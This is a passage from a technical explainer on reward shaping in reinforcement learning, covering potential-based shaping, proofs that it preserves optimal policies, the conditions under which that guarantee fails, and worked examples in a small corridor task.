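Designers usually find and fix such flaws by training an agent, watching what it does and changing the reward. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Their computational experiments showed that designers can overfit a reward function to one learning algorithm and its settings. They then observed reinforcement learning experts designing rewards and found signs of the same overfitting. The experts also tended to set the reward for each action according to how good it seemed in each state. But the algorithm maximises the sum of the rewards, so rewards that seem sensible individually can together favour behaviour the designer didn't intend, as they did with the bicycle.

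Wang, Tang and colleagues automated the cycle of trial and error. After a test run of 500 episodes, a program checks for warning signs, and the language model revises its reward function, up to three times. One warning sign is an average reward above 0.5 with a success rate below 20%, a pattern that circling produces. On DoorKey-8×8, reward functions from a single attempt led to 58% success on average, with enormous variation between runs, and revision raised this to 98%. On LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time without shaping, but only 38% with reward functions from a single attempt and 54% after revision.

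These comparisons overstate the benefit of revision, because the revision prompts also listed common mistakes in reward design. When single attempts received the same advice and a full description of the task's interface, none of six comparisons, covering two tasks and three language models, showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision. The warnings also hurt performance in a small test with three runs per condition, where removing the check for high reward with low success raised success on the task KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Because every agent trained with PPO, the study doesn't show whether the revised rewards are overfitted to PPO in the way Booth and colleagues describe.

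### What the usual remedies leave open

The simplest remedy is a smaller bonus. In the corridor, a designer can calculate how small the bonus must be, but only because the corridor's solution is already known. The safe size changes with γ and the final reward. No bonus is small enough to be safe without discounting or a penalty for each move. A very small bonus may also be too weak to guide the agent. Wang, Tang and colleagues found cases that looked like this, though they were rare and hard to tell apart from other training failures.

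A designer can instead give each bonus only once per episode. This limits the total bonus an agent can collect, which rules out endless loops but still allows detours. Suppose an agent starts in state 2 of the corridor and receives a bonus m the first time it enters state 0. Going straight to the goal has a return of 0.9, while fetching the bonus first has a return of 0.9m + 0.59. The detour is better once m exceeds 0.34. At γ = 0.99, the threshold falls to 0.04. The agent still reaches the goal, but by a policy that is not optimal for the task. The agent also needs a record of which bonuses it has collected, since otherwise the same move in the same state can give different rewards.

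Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the process reward only when the model chose the better answer. Without this rule, scores fell on five of the seven benchmarks. The rule suits a task with two possible answers, where even a guess often succeeds. In a task where success is rare, it would defeat the purpose of shaping, because an agent that never succeeds would never receive the bonus.

A penalty for repetition works only if the repetition is detected. Clay and colleagues expected models to "farm" early milestones by repeating them, so they subtracted 0.3 whenever the judge found a solution going in circles without reaching the answer. They also never let the reward fall below zero, so a circling solution with only the first two milestones loses 0.1 instead of 0.3. Wang, Wang and colleagues told their scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. Neither group measured how well its safeguard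 worked, and a model that rewords its repetitions might get past both.

For the bicycle, the natural repair is a penalty for driving away from the goal. Suppose a step left in the corridor is penalized by b, the same amount a step right earns. Without discounting, the two cancel on every lap. With discounting, the penalty counts for slightly less because it comes one move after the bonus, so endless laps from state 1 still return b/(1 + γ), a little over half of b. This does no harm in the corridor, where walking on to the goal earns more, but it could matter if a wall forced the agent to back up several steps before it could finish. A penalty of b/γ would make these laps worth zero, but only for an agent that starts them in state 1. Potential-based shaping instead sets the added rewards so that their total from any given state is the same whatever the agent does.

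## Potential-based shaping and the proof that it preserves optimal policies

To use potential-based shaping, a designer first gives every state a number, usually a guess at how promising the state is. The function Φ that assigns these numbers is the potential function. Whenever an action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the agent receives the task reward plus a shaping reward of

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

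Other shaping rewards may depend on the action, but this one depends only on the two states.

Ng and colleagues compared two tasks with the same states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, but with reward R in the original task and R + F in the shaped task. They proved that if F has the form above for some function Φ, the two tasks have the same optimal policies. This holds for any Φ, even a very bad guess. They also proved that if no Φ gives F this form, there are some transition probabilities and some task reward for which adding F changes which policies are optimal. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated feature selection, restates the strong version of this second result, that in such a case no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original one.

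The theorem assumes that Φ stays fixed during training. Without discounting, it also requires that every episode eventually ends and that the terminal state has a potential of zero.

### Adding up the shaping rewards

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Its discounted shaping rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The potential of s₂ cancels in the same way between the second and third brackets, and so on down the line. Only the two ends remain:

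total shaping reward = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. If s_T is a terminal state with a potential of zero, the first term is zero. If the episode never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, the first term approaches zero as T grows. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent cannot change because it does not choose its starting state.

In the corridor, let states 0 to 3 have potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let the goal have potential 0. With γ = 0.9, the shaping rewards are as follows.

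| State | Φ | Shaping reward for moving right | Shaping reward for moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.7 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −1.2 |

From state 3, the agent still does best by stepping straight into the goal, even though the −3 shaping reward for that step is three times the size of the task reward and brings the step's total to −2. If the agent first moves back to state 2 and then walks to the goal, it collects −1.2 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × (−2) = −2.19. The detour therefore reduces the return by 0.19, exactly as much as it did before the designer added the shaping reward.

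From state 1, an agent that walks to the goal collects a discounted shaping total of 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.81 × (−3) = −1. An agent that steps to state 2 and back collects 0.8 + 0.9 × (−1.1) = −0.19. If it repeats this loop forever, each round is worth 0.81 times the one before, so the total is −0.19/(1 − 0.81) = −1. Both totals equal −Φ(1). The task reward adds 0.81 to the first agent's return and nothing to the second's, so going to the goal is better by 0.81, as it was without shaping.

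### Loops do earn shaping rewards

People often explain the theorem by saying that a loop earns no shaping reward, because the agent loses on the way back what it gained on the way out. This is true without discounting. Klassen's slides repair the bicycle example in this way, by giving the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and the goal a potential of 9. A step back now costs the same 3 that a step forward earns. (The goal's potential of 9 is harmless here. Without discounting only differences in potential matter, so the designer could subtract 9 from every potential without changing any reward.)

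With discounting, an agent that leaves state s and returns to it after k steps earns a total shaping reward of (γ^k − 1)Φ(s), which has the opposite sign to Φ(s). Suppose the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, which gives −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. An agent that moves from state 1 to state 2 and back earns 1.2 and then −0.7, for a discounted total of 0.57. If it repeats this loop forever, the discounted total is 3. It also earns 0.4 each time it bumps into the wall in state 0.

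An agent that walks from state 1 to the goal also collects shaping rewards of 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 3. Looping earns the same total from shaping, so it has no advantage of the kind that caused the bicycle's flaw, and the task reward decides between looping and finishing.

### The proof from the Bellman equation

The telescoping sum covers whole episodes. Ng and colleagues also have a proof that works one step at a time and gives the new value of every action. It begins with the Bellman optimality equation of the original task, written here for Q and for moves with uncertain outcomes:

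Q*(s, a) = expected value of [R + γ · max Q*(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state and the expectation is over the next states that might follow.

Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again, moving the subtracted copy inside the maximum. This is legitimate because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so subtracting it from all of them lowers the maximum by exactly that amount. The result is

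Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = expected value of [R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are R + F, the reward of the shaped task. The equation therefore has the form of the Bellman optimality equation for the shaped task, with Q* − Φ in the place of the optimal values. With γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so the optimal values of the shaped task must be

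Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Within any state, the value of every action shifts by the same amount, so the best action stays best and tied actions stay tied. In state 3 of the corridor, for example, the values of moving right and left were 1 and 0.81. Subtracting the state's potential of 3 gives −2 and −2.19, which match the values found by adding up the rewards.

Both proofs hold even when an action's result is uncertain. The first applies to every possible sequence of states, and the second averages over the possible next states.

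The same shift applies to the values of any policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it therefore cancels out of the advantage, Q − V, for every policy, state and action. The shift also suggests putting Φ into the agent's initial estimates instead of its rewards, and Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the agent then makes the same updates.

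### The ranking of all policies

If every episode starts in the same state s₀, potential-based shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by Φ(s₀). If the starting state is random, the reduction is the average potential of the starting states. The shaped task therefore ranks all policies in the same order as the original task and preserves the differences between their expected returns, which is a stronger result than the theorem's guarantee about optimal policies.

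This matters because training often stops at a policy that isn't optimal. A policy within 0.05 of the best possible return in the shaped task is also within 0.05 in the original. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order for this reason, since the algorithms people use in practice often come with no guarantee of finding the best policy. (It also means that nobody can tell R from R + F by watching an agent that behaves optimally.)

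Added rewards that are not potential-based can preserve the optimal policy but change how the other policies rank. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 for every step right is too small to change the optimum. Consider two poor policies starting in state 0. The first steps right to state 1 and then moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 forever. The second has only a 1% chance of leaving state 0 on each move and otherwise bumps into the wall, but once it leaves, it walks straight to the goal.

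| Policy | Task reward only | With a bonus of 0.1 per step right | With potentials 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loops forever | 0 | 0.574 | 0 |
| Leaves state 0 slowly, then finishes | 0.067 | 0.098 | 0.067 |

The second policy is better at the task because it sometimes reaches the goal reasonably soon. With the bonus, however, the policy that never finishes scores almost six times as high, so an agent that compares only these two would choose it, even though the optimal policy has not changed.

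A shaping reward F that preserves the set of optimal policies in every environment and for every task reward also preserves the ranking of all policies by expected return. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove this in *Calculus on MDPs* with a task whose reward is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal. All policies must remain optimal when F is the only reward, so F must give them all the same expected return. Adding F to any other task reward then shifts all returns equally, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

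### Why no other added reward is always safe

To prove the second half of the theorem, we take any F that is not potential-based and find an environment in which it changes which policies are optimal. The argument below follows the construction of Jenner and colleagues but adds a small task reward to obtain the strong version.

Suppose first that F depends on the action, giving Δ more reward for action a than for action a′ even though both take the agent from state s to state s′. Consider an environment in which both actions always lead from s to s′, and the task reward is Δ/2 for taking a′ in s and zero otherwise. Under the task reward alone, a′ is better by Δ/2. With F added, a is better by Δ/2, so every optimal policy of the shaped task chooses a in s, which is suboptimal for the original task.

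That leaves shaping rewards that depend only on the two states. Take every endless route that starts in s, treating an agent that has finished as one that stays in the terminal state forever, and add up the discounted shaping rewards along each route. Suppose the total is the same for all routes from s, and that this is true of every state. We can then call the total −Φ(s). Each route consists of a first step to some state s′ and a route that continues from there, so

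−Φ(s) = F(s, s′) − γΦ(s′)

Rearranging this gives F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the potential-based form.

If F is not potential-based, there is therefore a state from which two routes have different totals. In an environment where the agent can follow either route with certainty and the task reward is zero, every policy is optimal, but F makes some choice on these routes worse than another. Adding a small task reward for the worse choice makes it the only correct one in its state. If this reward is small enough, F still outweighs it, and an optimal agent in the shaped task makes the wrong choice in that state.

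The proof also gives a way to test a shaping reward, by comparing the totals that different behaviors collect from the same state. The first section's bonus of 0.2 for every move fails in state 3 of the corridor, where staying in the corridor forever collects 2 and finishing collects 0.2. It would pass if the last move earned 2 instead, because finishing would then collect as much as staying. The potentials would be −2 in states 0 to 3 and 0 at the goal, so every ordinary move would earn 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2 and the last one would earn 0 + 2 = 2.

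### Added rewards that happen to be harmless

The converse means that every other F fails to preserve optimal policies in at least one environment, but this is not evidence that it fails in the designer's environment. Ng and colleagues make this qualification in their abstract, writing that other changes may lead to suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task.

Their proof allows for an environment in which any action might lead from any state to any other. Designers usually know that some moves are impossible. For instance, a robot on a grid cannot jump to the far corner. But Jenner and colleagues show that ruling out impossible moves often doesn't widen the choice of safe rewards. Potential-based shaping with bounded potentials remains the only option as long as the allowed moves meet one condition. Whenever a state can lead to two different next states, it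 must be possible, as far as the designer knows, that the agent reaches them by different actions.

The corridor meets this condition even though we know exactly where each move leads. A bonus of 0.1 for stepping right is safe there only because the reward for reaching the goal is 1. If that reward were 0.3, an agent in state 3 would get 0.4 for finishing and 0.47 for stepping back and looping between states 2 and 3. The designer therefore had to know the task reward as well as the map to make the bonus safe.

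Doubling every task reward also preserves the optimal policies, even though it amounts to adding F = R, which is generally not potential-based. This does not contradict the theorem, because in the converse F is fixed before a conflicting task reward is chosen, whereas here F changes with the task reward.

When outcomes depend on chance, some reward changes other than potential-based shaping are also harmless for any task reward. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. Adding 1 to the reward when the first state follows and subtracting 1 when the second follows leaves the expected reward unchanged, so Q doesn't change either. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution. They show that, in a fixed environment, a reward change preserves a policy's advantages if and only if it combines potential-based shaping with S′-redistribution. But S′-redistribution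 depends on the exact probabilities. If the first state actually follows 60% of the time, the change adds an average of 0.2 to the action's reward.

They also describe all the changes that preserve only the optimal policies of a fixed environment. A new reward R₂ does so if there is some function Ψ of the state such that

expected value of [R₂ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal for the original reward. Ψ acts as the new optimal value function. The class is much wider than potential-based shaping and includes the 0.1 bonus in the corridor. But a designer who wants to check the condition has to know which actions are optimal, and a designer who knows that has little need for shaping. Potential-based shaping is useful largely because nobody has to solve the task to know that it is safe.

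### The comparison with physics

The word "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to lift a weight against gravity depends only on its starting and ending heights, not on the path between them. Physicists call a force field with this property conservative. Jenner and colleagues make the comparison precise by treating states as points in a network, F as the counterpart of a force, and the return as the counterpart of the energy added up along a path.

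Discounting weakens the analogy. In the corridor with potentials 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, an agent that steps directly from state 1 to state 2 earns a shaping reward of 0.8. An agent that goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1 and to state 2 again earns 0.458. Both paths start and end in the same states, but the final potential is discounted more heavily on the longer path. Two finite paths with the same start and end are certain to give the same shaping reward only if they also have the same number of steps.

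Physicists can often check whether a field is conservative by computing its curl, which measures how much the field circulates around each point. Jenner and colleagues define a discounted version, which compares pairs of two-step paths with the same start and end. From state 1, the agent can step right and come back, or step left and come back. With the potentials above, both trips earn −0.19. With a bonus of 0.1 per step right, the first earns 0.1 and the second 0.09. This difference shows that the bonus is not potential-based.

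But the check can miss a dangerous reward. Suppose the designer subtracts 2 when the agent enters the goal and adds nothing elsewhere. Finishing then earns −1 in total, so the best policy is never to finish. Yet no two different two-step paths from the same state both end at the goal, so every comparison is equal and the curl is zero. A zero curl guarantees safety only if any two moves out of the same state can lead back to a common state one step later. State 3 of the corridor does not meet this condition, because an agent that has entered the goal stays there, while one that has stepped back to state 2 is still two moves from it.

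Potentials that grow without limit cause another difficulty, but only in environments with infinitely many states. Suppose an agent starts at 0 on an endless line, goes right or left, and must then keep going that way. Let Φ be 1 at the start, γ^(−n) at n steps to the right, and 0 everywhere to the left. Each step right then earns γ · γ^(−(n+1)) − γ^(−n) = 0, while the first step left earns −1 and later ones earn 0. This F has the potential-based form, yet it gives a higher return for going right, because the final term γ^T Φ(s_T) stays at 1 on that path instead of shrinking to zero.

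### Choosing a potential

Any potential preserves the optimal policies under the theorem's conditions, so a designer can choose one for how much it might help the agent learn. Ng and colleagues suggest the optimal value function, Φ = V*. The optimal value of every state in the shaped task is then V* − V* = 0. In the corridor, each step right earns a total reward of exactly 0, and each step left earns its advantage from the first section's table, such as −0.19 in state 3. The agent can therefore tell from the reward for a single move whether that move was a mistake and how large a mistake it was.

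The paper's experiments used rough estimates of V*. In the first set, an agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each step cost 1, there was no discounting, and a move went in the intended direction with a probability of 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. An agent heading for the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress per move. The number of moves it needs is therefore roughly the distance to the goal, counted in horizontal and vertical steps, divided by 0.8. This gave the potential

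Φ₀(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8

Without shaping, a move toward the goal and a move away from it both earn −1. Away from the edges, shaping adds an average of 1 to the reward for an attempted move toward the goal, for an average total of 0, and subtracts an average of 1 for an attempted move away, for an average total of −2. The researchers also tried half of Φ₀, which makes the average totals −0.5 and −1.5. This tests a potential that ranks the states sensibly but gets the size of their values wrong.

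In the second set of experiments, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential depended on how many of these subgoals the agent had completed:

Φ₀(s) = −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. The 0.5 treats the agent as being, on average, halfway to its next subgoal. If t were 20, the potential would start at −18 and rise by 4 with each flag, and reaching the goal would earn the last 2. The agent would receive no shaping reward between flags. For Φ to be a function of the state, the state had to include which flags the agent had already picked up, and the researchers enlarged it accordingly. They also tested a more finely tuned estimate, Φ₁.

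Ng and colleagues report that distance-based and subgoal-based potentials can substantially reduce learning time. Their experiments show this in simple grids, with potentials designed by people who already knew roughly how far away the goal was. A poorly guessed potential would also have preserved the optimal policies, but it might not have reduced learning time.

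## The conditions on which the guarantee depends

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies because an agent that gains potential by entering a state loses the same amount, after discounting, when it leaves. Any shaping reward that does not cancel must not depend on what the agent does. Several common task setups break one of these requirements, usually without any visible sign.

### Terminal states

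When an episode ends in state s_T, no later shaping reward cancels the potential of s_T. The discounted shaping rewards add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the agent influences the first term by choosing where and when to finish.

Suppose the corridor has a second exit, a dead end one step from state 0, which ends the episode with a task reward of 0. The designer has set the goal's potential to 0 but left the dead end's potential at 1. An agent that takes this exit from state 0 receives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Walking to the goal gives a return of only 0.729, so the best policy is now to leave by the dead end.

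*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) examines the general problem and gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Entering the first yields 1000γ from the potential and entering the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the ending with no reward scores higher whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. The solution is to set Φ = 0 at every terminal state.

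In earlier work, Grześ had proposed a different fix, giving no shaping reward on the last move. This only shifts the problem back one step, because the agent keeps the potential of the state before the ending. If a side room with a potential of 4 lay between state 0 and the dead end, the agent would receive 3.6 for entering the room and lose none of it when it moved to the dead end. That is more than the 2.916 it would receive by taking the route to the goal.

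Giving all endings the same nonzero potential is safe without discounting, since every finished episode then receives the same amount. With discounting, the amount depends on when the agent finishes, as with the first section's bonus of 0.2 per move. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding a constant c to every reward is the same as using a constant potential of c/(γ − 1). For c = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, that potential is −2 in every state, including the goal. Entering the goal from state 3 therefore has a leftover term of 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8, which outweighs the task reward of 1. The same constant would be harmless in a task that never ends.

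### Time limits

A time limit also ends the episode, and it can do so in any state. Suppose the corridor, with potentials 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, allows exactly four moves from state 0. An agent that always walks right just reaches the goal, for a return of 0.729. An agent that first moves into the wall and then walks right is in state 3 when time runs out. It keeps a leftover of 0.9⁴ × 3 = 1.97, so its shaped return is higher than that of the agent that reaches the goal.

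Grześ derives the rule that the potential counts as zero in whatever state an episode stops. The same state can keep its usual potential when the agent passes through it earlier. Under this rule, the last move from state 2 to state 3 in the example earns −2 instead of 0.7, and the late arrival returns 0 in total. Because the same move now earns different amounts at different times, the agent's state should include how many moves are left. The agent needs this information anyway if the limit is part of the task.

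Many time limits are not part of the task. A designer may stop a robot after 1,000 steps just to restart it somewhere else. The algorithm can then add the estimated value of the last state, as Hung and colleagues did, and that state's potential should be left unchanged. If an agent is cut off just after moving from state 2 to state 3, the shaped value of that move should be 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. The usual calculation gives this value by adding the shaping reward of 0.7 to 0.9 times state 3's shaped value of −2. If the designer sets the last state's potential to zero and the algorithm still adds the estimate, the result is −2 − 1.8 = −3.8.

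Grześ states the zero rule for every episode that stops, without this exception, and so do Müller and Kudenko. The derivation counts only the rewards inside the episode, so the rule fits algorithms that treat the cut-off as a real ending. An algorithm should either include both the potential and the value estimate at the cut-off or set both to zero.

Setting the potential to zero can also remove the benefit of shaping. The R-max algorithm learns a model of its environment and plans with it. It assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible return, and its planned routes stop there. If the potential is zero at all these stopping points, the agent explores exactly as it would without shaping, however good the potential is elsewhere. Grześ therefore allows unknown states to have any potential of zero or more, so that the planner prefers the promising ones,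 and proves that R-max remains optimistic about what it has not tried. The leftover term is useful here and disappears once the agent knows the state.

### The same discount factor in both places

The shaping reward contains a γ, and so does the return. Designers sometimes drop the first one and pay the plain difference Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), which looks more natural: one unit for each step forward and minus one for each step back. In the corridor with potentials 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, an agent that starts in state 1 and moves back and forth between states 1 and 2 then collects

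1 − 0.9 + 0.81 − … = 1/1.9 = 0.526

An agent that walks to the goal collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × (−3 + 1) = 0.28, so looping is now the better policy.

The plain difference in potential equals the correct shaping reward plus (1 − γ)Φ(next state). The agent therefore gets a small extra reward for entering each state, proportional to that state's potential, and it can keep getting this reward forever by staying where the potential is high. Raising γ makes each extra reward smaller but gives more weight to later ones. At γ = 0.99, looping gives a return of 0.50, compared with 0.03 for walking to the goal.

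The mistake can go unnoticed because it is sometimes harmless. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the extra reward is negative in every state except the goal, so it acts as a small penalty for taking too long. From state 1, going to the goal then returns 3.52, while looping still returns 0.526. A designer who tested only this potential might conclude that the γ in the formula does not matter.

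### Advice about actions

The proof needs a potential that depends on the state alone, but a designer's knowledge is often about actions, such as "turn right at this junction". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced two kinds of shaping that use a potential Φ(s, a) of both state and action. In look-ahead advice, the shaping reward is

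F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum telescopes as before, but what remains is −Φ(s, a), and the agent chooses a.

Suppose an adviser recommends moving right in state 3 by giving that action a potential of 0.5 and every other action a potential of 0. In the original task, moving right is worth 1 and moving left is worth 0.81. Shaping lowers the value of moving right to 0.5 and leaves moving left at 0.81, so the recommended action now looks worse even though the advice is correct. This happens because the agent earns the potential when it arrives in state 3 about to move right, and loses it when it makes that move. If it moves left first, it can earn the potential again when it returns.

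An agent that picks the action with the higher value may never settle on one. If it always steps back, it no longer earns anything for arriving in state 3, and the value of stepping back falls to 0. Moving right, worth 0.5, is then better, but once the agent moves right, stepping back again has the higher value.

To correct this, the agent must add the potential back when it chooses an action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule as taking the action with the largest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q′ is the value in the shaped task. In state 3, this sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for moving right and 0.81 for moving left, as in the original task. A designer who uses look-ahead advice therefore has to change both the agent's reward and how it chooses actions.

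Look-back advice avoids this by comparing the current action with the previous one:

F = Φ(s, a) − Φ(previous state, previous action)/γ

The agent earns an action's potential as soon as it takes the action and gives it back on the next move, divided by γ to make up for the delay. From any point onward, the remaining total is the negative of the previous action's potential divided by γ, which the current choice cannot affect. Because this total depends on how the agent reached the state, an agent that keeps one estimate per state and action sees additional noise. The terminal condition applies here too. No later move takes back the potential of the final action, so that potential has to count as zero. The advice to move right in state 3 would then be worth nothing, since that move always ends the episode.

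These rules suit agents that rank actions by value. Other agents learn a policy that is meant to stay random, for instance through soft Q-learning, which also rewards the agent for varying its choices. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) shows that optimal policies of this kind remain optimal under potential-based shaping, and that soft Q-learning can still learn one.

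### Tasks without an end or without discounting

For episodes that never end, the proof assumed that the potential is bounded, which is always true when the number of states is finite. This assumption is stronger than necessary. A potential that rises by 1 with every step has no upper limit, but at γ = 0.9 the leftover term γ^T Φ(s_T) is already below 0.003 after 100 steps. The term fails to vanish when the potential grows as fast as γ^T shrinks, as on the endless line in the previous section.

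Without discounting, the term does not shrink. In the corridor with γ = 1, the running total for an agent that loops between states 1 and 2 alternates between 1 and 0 without converging. Walking to the goal from state 1 gives 1 + 1 − 3 + 1 = 0, but looping has no definite total to compare with this. Grześ excludes such cases by assuming that an undiscounted task either has a limited number of steps or has a goal that the agent can reach from every state, with negative rewards everywhere else. A penalty of 0.01 per move would be enough in the corridor, because the total for looping would then fall without limit.

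Some tasks, such as keeping a chemical process productive, run forever and have no natural discount factor. For these, designers can have the agent maximise its average reward per step. The right shaping reward is then the undiscounted difference Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). Over T steps it adds up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which is bounded, so its average per step approaches zero as T grows.

Here it is a mistake to use a γ below 1 in the shaping reward. Suppose that each time the agent enters state 4, it receives a reward of 1 and immediately returns to state 0, and that states 0 to 3 have potentials of 0, 2, 4 and 6. With the plain difference in potentials, the shaping rewards cancel over a four-move lap, and the agent receives 1 per lap. With γ = 0.9 in the shaping reward, they add up to −1.2, so each lap totals −0.2. The agent then does better by bumping into the wall in state 0 for a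 reward of 0.

### Hidden information

Often an agent cannot observe the full state. The proof still works if the state is replaced by the agent's history of observations and actions, or by its belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in, updated after every observation. A potential can therefore depend on either one.

Suppose a robot is looking for a key in one of two rooms, and the potential is the probability of the more likely room. With a discount factor of 0.9, a glance through a doorway that raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.9 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.31, so the robot is rewarded immediately for gathering information. The terminal condition matters here too, because if the potential stayed at 0.9 when the episode ended, the robot would be rewarded for knowing where the key was even if it never fetched it.

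Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, use a potential over histories. A person names a few states that the agent should pass through in order, and the potential is a constant times the number of them reached so far. They prove that the shaping shifts the return by −Φ(history), whatever action the agent takes next.

This settles the comparison between actions on a single visit to a state, but an agent that keeps one estimate per position mixes visits with different histories. Let state 2 of the corridor be a subgoal that adds a potential of 1 once the agent has reached it. Suppose that in state 1 the agent has moved left only before reaching the subgoal and right only after reaching it, and has acted optimally after each move. Its returns are 0.66 for left and 0.81 − 1 = −0.19 for right, so the worse action looks better.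 Recording the reached subgoals in the agent's state removes the problem, and Ng and colleagues did this with flags. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) states more generally that a claim about unchanged optimal policies holds only for a state or history that contains enough information to calculate the potential.

### Several agents

With several learning agents, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so there may be no single optimal policy to preserve. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone.

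Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that potential-based shaping leaves the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. Each agent may have its own potential, as long as it is zero in terminal states. The single-agent argument still applies because, if the other agents' policies stay fixed, they are part of the environment, and shaping lowers the value of all of an agent's options in a state by the same amount. Lu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any other shaping reward depending only on the current and next states can change the equilibria in some game. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko independently proved the first result in the same year.

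When the terminal condition fails, shaping can change a game's equilibria. In one small game, two agents receive the same rewards and make two moves. On the first move, the first agent chooses between a safe branch, which always pays 9, and a risky branch, which pays 10 if the agents' second actions match and −10 if they do not. Without shaping, the equilibria lead to payoffs of 9 and 10. Grześ shows that a large enough potential on the −10 ending creates a new equilibrium there. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 30, a mismatch earns −10 + 0.9 × 30 = 17, which is more than the agents get for matching.

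Even with correct potentials, shaping can affect which equilibrium the agents reach, because the theorem covers only which equilibria exist. Agents that choose their second action at random match half the time, so early on the risky branch is worth about 0 and the safe one looks better. If the designer gives the first state of the risky branch a potential of 20, the first agent earns 18 for entering it and may keep doing so until its estimates reflect the loss of 20 on the next move. By then the two agents may have learned to match and earn 10. A badly chosen potential could just as easily steer them to the worse outcome. The choice of equilibrium matters because two equilibria can differ in value for every agent, whereas a single agent's optimal policies all have the same value.

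| Condition | What can go wrong without it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Zero potential at every true ending | The agent prefers a worthless ending with a high potential (0.9 against 0.729) | Set Φ = 0 there, including at time limits that belong to the task |
| Consistent treatment of cut-offs | Value estimates are wrong by γΦ of the last state | Keep Φ if the algorithm adds an estimated value; otherwise set it to 0 |
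| The same γ in the shaping reward and the return | Looping beats finishing (0.526 against 0.28) | Use the return's γ, or γ = 1 for average reward |
| A potential of the state alone | The recommended action looks worse (0.5 against 0.81) | Add Φ(s, a) back when choosing, or use look-back advice |
| A leftover term that vanishes | Potentials that grow too fast favour some routes; undiscounted loops have no definite total | Bound Φ; without discounting, make sure episodes end |
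| A state that contains what Φ depends on | Estimates mix visits that have different shifts | Add the belief, history or subgoal record to the state |
| Zero terminal potential for every agent in a game | A new equilibrium appears at a bad outcome | Set each agent's Φ to 0 at endings; which equilibrium the agents reach may still change |

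## When shaping speeds learning and when it does not

Of two potentials that leave the optimal policies unchanged, one can speed up learning while the other slows it down. For an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, the effect depends on how the potentials compare with the values it is trying to learn.

### A head start in the Q-table

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each transition, it adds to that estimate α times the error

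r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Wiewiora compares two such agents. Agent A receives shaping rewards and starts from some table of estimates. Agent B receives only the task reward, but each entry in its starting table is higher than A's by Φ(s), the potential of that state. If both agents go through the same transitions, B's estimates always stay exactly Φ(s) above A's.

The proof is by induction. The gap is Φ(s) at the start, by construction. Suppose it is still Φ(s) everywhere before some transition. A's error is

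r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ · max Q_A(s′, a′) − Q_A(s, a)

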